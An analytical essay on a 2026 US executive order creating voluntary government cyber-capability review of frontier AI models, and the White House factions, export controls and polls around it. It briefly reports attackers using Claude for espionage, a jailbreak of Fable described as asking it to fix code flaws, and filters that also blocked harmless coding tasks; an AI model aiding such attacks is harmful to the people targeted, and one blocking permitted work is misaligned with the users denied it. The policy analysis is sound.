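There is strong evidence that AI models can find serious flaws in widely used software, a lot of which banks run, but much less evidence that an attacker could use the models to stop payments across the banking system. Bloomberg noted that none of the flaws Anthropic had described concerned financial institutions specifically. The closest was a web browser flaw that would let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. A thief could use this to steal from customers, but it would not shut down Fedwire, and Mueller did not report that anyone had found a flaw in Fedwire itself.

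Attackers were already using AI before Mythos. In November 2025, according to MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. Investigators concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude to carry out the attacks. This makes the first steps of the banking scenario more believable, although spies usually want to stay hidden and would have little reason to cause a conspicuous outage.

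A later case was an intrusion involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, Crosman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that the intrusion had not directly affected the financial industry. She considered it a warning for banks starting to use AI agents, which can act on a computer without a person directing each step.

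In his annual letter to shareholders, quoted in FStech's *US treasury secretary Bessent met with top bankers over Anthropic cyber risks*, Dimon had called cyber risk "one of the biggest" threats to the financial industry. He and the other bank chiefs are in a good position to know. But according to Bloomberg, banks had also complained about regulators requiring them to hold capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks.

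The probability of a systemic attack is unknown, but Bessent's case does not require it to be high. One system handles $4.6 trillion a day and has no adequate substitute, so even a small chance of a long outage could justify briefly delaying the release of a few models, as long as the delay helped the banks prepare.

### What a voluntary review would miss

The government's review would end when trusted partners received the model, so banks' time for patching would depend on how long the developer then waited before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's partners had already had Mythos for about seven weeks when the company announced in late May that it would soon release models of the same class to customers. A developer under more commercial pressure might allow much less time.

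Developers could also decline to take part. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing that relying only on voluntary measures would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop. The arrangement did not cover foreign developers. In May, Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so", as quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). He concluded that the country needed to strengthen its computer systems now. Bessent wanted that too, and early access to American models is one way to do it, because Chinese models can't exploit a flaw that a bank has already patched.

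The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, depends on companies reporting flaws, but banks might hesitate to do so. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws there could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A bank that feared this could fix its own systems quietly, and other banks with the same flaw would not hear about it.

### Warren's letter

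Warren wrote to Bessent on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the June order. She agreed that Mythos could make attacks on banks much easier, but argued that the administration had weakened the agencies and rules meant to protect banks. In 2025 it had cut the workforce of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by almost one-third. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws and gives banks confidential advice, and Warren said it now had fewer resources to do so. She also criticised the administration for dismissing government technologists and cutting the number of bank examiners.

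Warren's most specific complaint was about a rule that two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed in October 2025. The rule would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", which examiners can order a bank to stop. Examiners would have to show that a problem was likely to cause material financial harm, whereas possible harm might have been enough before. Models like Mythos find large numbers of software flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and Warren argued that such flaws might not meet the new standard.

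The regulators proposed the rule six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they could not have had the model in mind, and the proposal accepts that cybersecurity deficiencies can count as unsafe practices. Warren objected that Bessent had not changed course since. She wrote that he had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access to the model. This was a little unfair, because he had also helped to shape the June order. She gave him until 16 June to answer eight questions, including whether the Treasury had analysed the risks from the cuts at CISA.

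Warren has long opposed bank deregulation and would probably have objected to the rule even without Mythos. Her point about CISA is stronger, because the administration's own plan relied on the agency to get defensive tools to community banks. JPMorgan Chase had early access to Mythos and could afford a large security staff, but a rural bank might need CISA's help to patch its systems before an attack.

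## The case against review made by Sacks

Sacks agreed with Bessent that the country had to repair its software quickly. On 11 May, ten days before he called Trump, he said in a television interview that Americans should "scan our code bases to find latent vulnerabilities" and patch them. But he saw no need for the government to vet new American models. He said an "FDA for AI" would be "solving a problem I don't think we have" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*).

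The May draft proposed a voluntary review, not an FDA for AI, so Sacks objected to what the review might turn into and how much time it would take. He also had an older complaint that AI rules tend to help the companies that ask for them.

### How a voluntary review could become compulsory

According to Kahn's summary of Politico's reporting, Sacks told Trump that the review could act as a de facto licensing regime and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

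A government that wants to license AI models needs a test, a threshold, trained staff and the legal power to stop a release. Under the May draft, the government would have started work on the first three. A later president who wanted to require licences would have had much less to build, and companies would already have been used to handing over their models.

The review could also have become compulsory in practice, though not in law. If a company skipped it and criminals then used its model to attack hospitals, customers and insurers would ask why the company had not let the government look at the model first. Other companies would then probably submit their next models whether they wanted to or not. The draft's clause against licensing would not have prevented this, because it limited only what agencies could do.

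However, the same reasoning counts against almost any voluntary arrangement, including one Sacks relied on. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and Axios confirmed that leading developers were submitting models to CAISI for voluntary testing. That testing could become mandatory too. Cancelling the order also would not have stopped a future president from hastily imposing a licensing requirement after a serious attack. Officials also had other ways to hold back a model, as Lutnick showed in June when he imposed export controls on Anthropic.

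### The lead over China

Sacks told Larry Kudlow in an interview on 8 June that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he was right, a full 90-day review would have used up a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review would use up a ninth to a sixth.

These fractions make the setback look larger than it probably would be. A review delays the release of a model, but the developer can work on the next one in the meantime. If every American company waited 90 days before releasing each model, customers would get each one about three months later, but the delays would not accumulate. A six-month lead in released models would shrink to three months and stay there. The lead inside the laboratories would shrink only if companies needed the income or the feedback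 from one release to build the next model, and they may well need both. Semafor reported that the industry already faced supply shortages and slow energy projects, and feared that AI rules would slow it further.

Sacks himself distinguished between the two kinds of lead in July, when he wrote that the gap was even larger if one counted "what's in the lab". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use a model during the review, so a delay would do them little harm. It would do more harm in the competition for customers, who might build their products on a Chinese model if the American one came out three months late. His argument is therefore stronger on commercial grounds than on military ones.

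A delay could also have hurt defenders. A small software firm outside the trusted partners would have had to wait for the public release before using a model to check its own code. If Chinese developers matched the model in the meantime, attackers could have had a comparable one before that firm did. An industry source also told Axios it was unclear whether a company could share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests during the American review.

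Fortune (2026) reported in January, before Anthropic announced Mythos, that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the race. In the Kudlow interview, he compared worries about AI to worries about climate change and said there was "very little evidence" for the imminent catastrophe that people used to justify government intervention. He added that he was open to evidence and that the government should act if there was a real problem.

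But in the same interview he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which is the danger the order addressed. His doubts about AI catastrophes in general are a reason to keep a review narrow, but they do little to show that the government should not review models that are unusually good at hacking.

### Rules that favour large companies

Sacks discussed his complaint about large companies before the dispute, in November 2025, on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's summary, *David Sacks* (2025), described a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were pushing. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests, for example by asking for rules that established companies can afford and new competitors cannot. The summary also called open source software, which anyone can download and modify,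 America's "secret weapon".

This could apply to the May draft, because a company would need staff to deal with the security agencies about a classified test, and a firm with a large Washington office would be better placed to become a trusted partner.

The government was already treating companies unequally. Kahn wrote that the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. This supports Sacks's suspicion of officials who decide case by case. But these officials were acting without an order, and a common test might have made them treat the two companies more alike.

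The claim about small companies is weaker. Few of them can afford to train a model that would exceed the threshold, so the review would mostly have slowed the large developers. It is also unclear whether Sacks used this argument in May, because Cai and colleagues did not list it among the things he told Trump.

### How his position moved

In mid-May Sacks and Wiles were on the same side. Axios reported that both had moved quickly to play down Hassett's comparison with drug approval. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

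Most of the May draft dealt with the repairs Sacks had asked for on television, which may be why he first said he could accept it. When he changed his mind and Trump cancelled the signing, the measures he supported were delayed along with the review.

Sacks stayed opposed for at least several days afterwards. In a late May post quoted by WIRED, he wrote that Trump understood that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". The magazine described him as opposing Wiles, who was trying to revive the order.

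On 2 June Sacks praised the version Trump had just signed. In a post quoted by the conservative media site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime". He also called the shorter review a "game changer", because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The regulatory news service MLex also reported the "game changer" remark in *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

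The clause against licensing cannot explain why he changed his mind, because it was already in the May draft. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks and Baasch had pushed for the clause. If so, they had probably won it before 21 May. The source also credited Sacks with keeping the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The review in the May draft was voluntary too, so either he had already won that argument or someone reopened it after the cancellation.

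The shorter review period better explains why Sacks accepted the June order. A later president might still make the review compulsory, but a compulsory review of 30 days would do less damage than one of 90. Sacks could therefore have been sincere about both objections and still have accepted the order.

He also said in the post that the order was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. A minor update, such as the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would not count. Reviews would therefore be much rarer and less of a burden on the companies. But he described this limit as something people had agreed on in discussions he took part in. Officials had not yet set the threshold, so the limit would hold only if they wrote it into the test.

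In July the argument turned to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI had released one called Kimi K3, and some officials wanted restrictions. Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions for training their models on the outputs of American ones. Sacks wanted to leave the Chinese models alone. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop," he wrote on 23 July, in a post quoted by WIRED. "As long as we keep releasing, we will stay ahead."

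Sacks's advice not to worry about a strong Chinese model is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks. In May he had called the hacking abilities of future Chinese models "the real issue", and in June, six weeks before giving that advice, he had described the American lead as so thin that every month mattered. He had some evidence for his new position, since Lutnick's department had found that Kimi K3 did worse than leading American models on key tests. But he argued for fewer restrictions both times, citing a small lead against American rules and a comfortable one against restricting Chinese models.

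### The companies and his allies in government

OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the May draft. When Trump signed the June order, Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", as quoted by WIRED.

The draft would have added little to what these two companies were already doing. Both had limited their most capable models to selected partners, so a period of restricted access was already part of their plans. Someone who shares Sacks's view of regulatory capture might say they were happy to see their own practice become the standard for everyone else. But they also had the most advanced hacking models, so a delay would have affected them first. Semafor reported that OpenAI was also pushing for state-level rules, with the White House's approval.

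Other companies objected mainly to the details. Several AI executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share models as early as 90 days before release. One person told Cai and colleagues that, besides a 14-day limit, industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the review. These requests suggest that the companies accepted some government role. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly sided with Sacks, but Musk and Meta disputed the reports of their calls, so it is unclear what, if anything, either man objected to.

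Inside the White House, Sacks's clearest ally was Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council. According to Axios, he had worked with Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley adviser, to influence AI policy in Congress. They wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws. Sacks argued that this "one rulebook" would be better than a patchwork of state rules. Axios did not report why Baasch opposed a licence, but his work on state laws suggests that he shared Sacks's general aim of limiting the rules that AI companies face. He became more important to Sacks in June, as Krishnan prepared to leave.

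### His investments

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Its investments include the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that is very critical of him. His critics object that he shaped policy for an industry in which he had a large financial stake.

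Conflict-of-interest laws are supposed to stop federal employees from profiting from their government work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers so he could advise on crypto and AI while keeping some investments. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, a TechCrunch article, dated the crypto waiver to March 2025 and the AI waiver to June. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dated both to March. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

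Public documents showed that Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

Senators had also raised the matter in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, which cited reports that Sacks's government role had been scaled back because he did not want to give up Craft. In another letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), senators asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days a year allowed for a temporary employee.

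Sacks replied that he had divested and that the job had cost him money. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that by March 2025 Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. NPR also reported that he had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. His reply to critics is stronger on crypto than on AI, where he and his firm still held hundreds of investments.

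Sacks probably had only an indirect financial stake in the May draft. The review would have covered only the few companies that build the most capable models, and he had sold his holdings in two likely candidates, Meta and xAI. A company like Replit is more likely to use such models than to train one, so a delay would have made it wait longer for better models. But his firm would also benefit if investors stayed enthusiastic about AI, and they might have seen the order as a first step towards heavier regulation.

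Sacks's waivers date from his time as czar, and it is unclear how the conflict-of-interest rules applied to a call he made as co-chair of an advisory council. His finances are a good reason to want more disclosure, but whether a 90-day review would have harmed the United States depends on how quickly Chinese developers catch up and how much a delay slows American ones.

### How he could prevail from outside

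By May Sacks could not give orders to the departments that wrote the draft, but he had what WIRED called a direct line to the president. The magazine reported that he also used his X account, which had 1.6 million followers, to influence the administration from outside.

Officials still treated Sacks as someone whose agreement they needed. They had briefed him on the draft, and one of them said he still had "his own staff". He seems to have kept most of his access after leaving the job of czar.

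Sacks also had an advantage because he was trying to block the order. Its drafters needed several departments to agree on a text and then Trump to sign it, while Sacks only had to persuade Trump, who already disliked regulation, not to sign. An official told WIRED that resolving the infighting mattered only "if it gets Trump to yes".

He did not need public support either. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including the former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week urging the president to test and approve powerful models before their release. Kahn also cited a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its wording may have favoured these results. Even so, the May draft was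 much milder than what most of these voters said they wanted.

Sacks had less success once Wiles organised the officials on the other side. He got a shorter review, but WIRED called the June order a victory for Wiles. By late July Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross were all taking their AI proposals to her before they reached Trump, though Sacks could still call him directly. WIRED reported that her decision was invariably final.

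## The Pentagon, the cyber director and the Commerce Department

The officials who took AI proposals to Wiles held a range of positions on review, beyond simple support or opposition. "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides," a senior White House official told WIRED in July.

In late May, Nerozzi and Cai identified three factions in Politico's *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*. Hegseth and Michael were "AI hawks", Wiles and Bessent were in the middle, and Sacks favored lighter regulation. According to TechCentral.ie, this grouping came from two anonymous senior White House officials. It was a rough one, and an official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* thought Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". Lutnick didn't clearly fit into any of the factions,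 because his department could already test new models without an executive order.

### The case for keeping models from China

Officials said Hegseth and Michael feared that China would obtain models like Mythos. The officials did not explain the reasoning behind that fear, but one can infer it.

A foreign intelligence service could open an account through a front company. It could also steal the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on its own computers. Or it could ask the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. A voluntary review would prevent none of this, because the government's role ends when the developer shares the model with its partners. Defenders could use the extra weeks to patch their software, but many hospitals and utilities run old systems that take years to replace, and until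 then it matters who can use the models that find the flaws.

Michael made part of this case publicly at a Politico security conference, where he called Mythos a "national security moment" and said the government had never seen anything like it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor*. He wanted agencies to use it to find and patch their own flaws, but he still refused to accept Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier. Several people told Defense One (2026) that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already testing the model.

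But Michael also predicted that Google, xAI and others would soon have similar models, which makes it harder to justify a barrier around one of them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* made the same objection and added that some of the companies catching up were Chinese. A barrier would then gain the United States only months. The hawks could reply that defenders need those months, a position close to Bessent's. They differ from him in wanting limits on who could use a model after its release, when his voluntary review would be over.

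The two men may not have fought hard for this. WIRED reported that the Pentagon took a "back-seat role" in drafting the order and that Michael cared more about getting early access to new models for his own department. The May draft already let the NSA's director decide which models it covered, so the Pentagon had less reason to fight than Hegseth's complaint about a weak order suggests. The hawks also got something outside the order. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump signed a memo in June telling agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

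### Bessent and Cairncross

Bessent complained that Cairncross was too slow. The two also disagreed about which of them was responsible for what, according to Cai and colleagues. Axios reported in June that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved.

Bessent had some reason to be impatient. One official told Politico that officials had known about Mythos since February, but Cairncross's office began working with the big AI companies only at the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Still, a draft existed by 8 May and the White House was ready to sign it on 21 May, which is quick for an order that assigns work to so many agencies. Staff also told WIRED that Cairncross, who had no background in technology, took the hard security problems seriously and let them do their jobs.

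His office seems to have saved time by limiting who was involved. Its lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and a source said the order skipped the usual interagency process, according to TechCentral.ie. Departments had still spent weeks negotiating the wording, as Kahn reported, so they presumably did it informally. That would have made a dispute over who was in charge more likely.

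The order was already late when Sacks called Trump. On 13 May Axios reported that disagreements among officials and Trump's trip to Beijing that week were holding it up. Cai and colleagues wrote that the White House had "again delayed" the order on 21 May. Neither report blamed the earlier delay on Bessent and Cairncross in particular, but two officials who dispute each other's responsibilities are likely to slow a project they share. If they had finished a week or two sooner, the companies would have had less time to lobby against the 90-day review.

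### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

Cairncross was also in dispute with the Commerce Department. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post, 11 May) reported that the administration was split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in testing models. One person called it a "knife fight". MEXC's summary of the Post's report, *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), says Cairncross's office had proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

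Commerce already had CAISI. Lutnick had formed it in June 2025 by reorganising Biden's AI Safety Institute, and had told it to run unclassified tests and make voluntary agreements with companies, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his complaint at the time that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". The agreements gave his department early access to new models, and two people told WIRED that this was partly why he had little to do with the May draft.

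Each side had a reasonable argument. CAISI's staff do not necessarily see classified information, and Kahn noted that they may lack the advanced hacking expertise that the security agencies have. Commerce officials answered that CAISI had already built a testing system and hired specialists. They also argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. That article is a weak source, since it also said the May draft gave CAISI a formal mandate, which the leaked text did not. The companies seem to have been divided. Some industry officials reportedly wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the review, while OpenAI called in early June for a stronger CAISI.

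CAISI suffered several early setbacks. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but within days its staff had to take the page down without being told why. The June order, like the May draft, gave the classified test to other agencies, and it did not mention CAISI, as Axios noted. A week later Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do CAISI's work.

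The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) sided with CAISI in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He asked them to let it keep publishing where possible, and pointed out that its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The risk that an attacker might learn something from a published test of an American model is a poor reason to withhold the reports on Chinese ones.

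### The June export controls

Lutnick's department already had the power to control exports of sensitive technology without the order, and he used that power against Anthropic on 12 June.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the newest Mythos model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied to customers abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

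American citizens could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no practical way to separate citizens from foreign users at that scale (S&P Global, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was close to the hawks' fear. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not say what had convinced him. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

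Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic also told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised the jailbreak and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

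There is little evidence that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic influenced the decision, though the Brennan Center noted that some people suspected it had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed formal agreement from the Defense Department. He denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said Commerce had evaluated the risk, naming CAISI as the office that does such assessments. CAISI, which the June order left out, may therefore have supplied the grounds for the government's toughest action against an AI company that month.

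Lutnick's legal grounds were weak. He cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but applied his restriction to nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubted that answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model itself.

The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Fable 5 had been offline for nearly three weeks.

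In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic added filters that blocked more hacking tasks. The filters also blocked some harmless tasks, so for a while Fable passed certain routine coding jobs to an older model. The company promised the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. CAISI's staff had spent weeks developing the new safeguards with Anthropic. Lutnick thus got one company, without the Treasury or the NSA, to agree to roughly what the June order asked of all developers.

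The episode also tested the hawks' proposal. The barrier kept Fable and Mythos from Chinese users, but it also took them away from American defenders and allied governments. A narrower rule might avoid this if companies could reliably check who their users were, which Anthropic could not do at short notice in June.

### Bannon's letter and the polls

Outside the government, some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter oversight than any of the three camps did. In the letter Axios published three days before the planned signing, Bannon and other Trump allies asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before their developers deployed them, and compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. By then, even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

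Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. Its signatories included an official of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The institute also published the poll of Republican voters that Kahn cited, so the letter and the poll are not fully independent evidence of what Trump's base wanted.

Morning Consult also polled 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told them that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before its release, and asked whether they supported it. Of those polled, 47% supported the plan strongly and 30% somewhat. Mentioning Trump probably raised these numbers.

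ARI also asked people to choose between a quotation from Sacks, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and one from Bessent promising to "make sure that things stay safe". Respondents preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%, but few people would choose a slogan over a promise of safety. A third question, about how to oversee advanced systems, is more useful. 71% wanted the law to require independent security tests, 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all. None of these options matched the May draft, in which the government would have done the testing and companies could have refused.

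AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which more directly addressed the question that divided the White House, found that voters of all parties preferred a required review of the most capable models to a voluntary one by nearly three to one. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

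Republican voters and Trump voters are also not quite the same group. A May survey that looked at Trump's voters separately found that they were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026).

Together the polls are good evidence that Trump could have signed an order for a voluntary review without angering most of his voters. They are much weaker evidence about whether voters would have punished him for refusing, because people can favour a policy and still vote on other issues.

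### Policy and turf

The quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross seems to have been mostly about whose department would get the job. They worked together to revive the same order in late May, and the Journal counted its signing as a win for both. The rivalry Curi described in September between Commerce and Kratsios's science office looks similar, because a source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers" with no regulatory powers.

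Hegseth and Sacks disagreed about whether the government should restrict who can use a powerful model, and whether such restrictions would make America lose its lead. Moving the review to another agency would not have settled either question. Bannon's allies disagreed with nearly everyone in the White House about whether a company should need permission to release a powerful model.

Commerce and the intelligence agencies each wanted to test AI models, and the choice between them would have affected how strict the testing was and how much the public learned from it. Some intelligence officials thought testing should be mandatory, while Commerce had built its programme on voluntary agreements. An intelligence centre would also probably have kept its results secret, whereas Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, had been publishing its own.

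## Whether a voluntary review would become a licence

Sacks expected that companies would eventually need the government's permission to release a model. Bessent and Wiles wanted the government to get a first look at models, which companies could decline. Both sides accepted the June order, so its text shows what they could agree on. Within four weeks of the signing, the government had held back two companies' models, which gave an early test of Sacks's prediction.

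### The text Trump signed

Trump approved the revived order on the night of Monday 1 June, after a weekend of drafting and the meeting that Sacks joined by phone. He signed it the next day. The timing surprised people close to the process. According to WIRED, White House aides had told some companies that Trump would probably sign something eventually, but could not say when. Industry sources told Axios on Tuesday morning that negotiations were continuing.

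The Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), published that afternoon, said it was not yet clear how far the text had changed. The official version, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical to the draft that Gizmodo printed. That leaked draft is dated only "May XX", so the text Trump refused on 21 May could have differed slightly from it.

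| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Deadline for forming the clearinghouse | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for designing the test and the review | 60 days | 60 days |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The same |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA | The same |
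| Licensing disclaimer | Section 3 authorises no mandatory licence | The same words |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute, NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through that director |

Section 3(b) of the signed order lets developers give the government access to covered models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them to trusted partners. The change in the last row named Lutnick in the process, but only as someone the other agencies had to consult.

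The disclaimer in section 3(c) still applies only to section 3: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left out "in this section", which made the disclaimer sound much broader.

Under Section 5, the order does not "impair or otherwise affect" the powers that agencies already have by law. So an agency that could already stop a release, for example under export law, could still do so.

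### Warner and Bessent

On 3 June Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Bessent at a Senate Finance Committee hearing that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent answered that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

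Bessent was right that little had changed, but he named the wrong provision. The clearinghouse deadline was 30 days in both texts, while the review period was shortened from 90 days. He may have confused two provisions with similar numbers, but the mistake was convenient because it made a concession to the industry sound like a sign of urgency.

Warner said the draft he saw was "stronger than strictly voluntary" about the industry's participation. The leaked draft was not, so he had probably seen an earlier version. A stronger version may well have existed, since a source told Axios that some people had pushed for a mandatory framework.

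He had been much warmer the day before. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), he praised testing "on a collaborative basis" and strongly supported voluntary partnerships between the NSA and developers. The two positions are compatible if he was happy with voluntary testing of models but wanted firmer duties to help find and repair software flaws, which is the clearinghouse's job.

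Warner also said in his statement that he would watch for signs that the administration was using the testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service. A company that wanted its model reviewed quickly would find it hard to refuse an unrelated request from the same government. His concern was reasonable after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over the company's terms of use.

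### What each side gained

Wiles and Bessent got almost everything that was in the May draft. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, wrote that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Bessent could also now explore talks with China about a similar framework. WIRED reported that those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy, so his work on that policy and his work on China were more closely connected than his public remarks suggested.

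Sacks got a review 60 days shorter. Apart from that, the signed text gave him nothing that was not already in the May draft.

CSIS nevertheless thought that supporters of fast AI development were still in charge. It pointed out that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Cooksey was comparing the order with the draft Trump had refused, while CSIS was comparing it with the drug-style approval Hassett had suggested in the spring.

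Cooksey's comparison is the more useful one on licensing, because the June order kept everything in the May draft that might have become a licence.

### Six models in 90 days

The shorter window significantly reduced the likely delay. Neil Chilson's example of six releases in three months gives a rough idea of the difference, but no agency has published an estimate of the workload.

Suppose six models appear in 90 days, one every 15 days, and their developers submit all of them for the full review period. About six models would be under review at any time with a 90-day window, compared with about two with a 30-day window.

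Each developer then waits at most 30 days before sharing its model with trusted partners. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described 90 days as longer than "an entire product cycle". A developer that waited the full 90 days might have had a successor ready before its partners received the first model.

The reviewers gain less than these figures suggest, because they still have to finish a model every 15 days. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* says CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, so suppose 24 people do all the work. With six models under review, four people can work on each for 90 days, for a total of 360 days of work per model. With two under review, twelve people can work on each for 30 days, which gives the same total.

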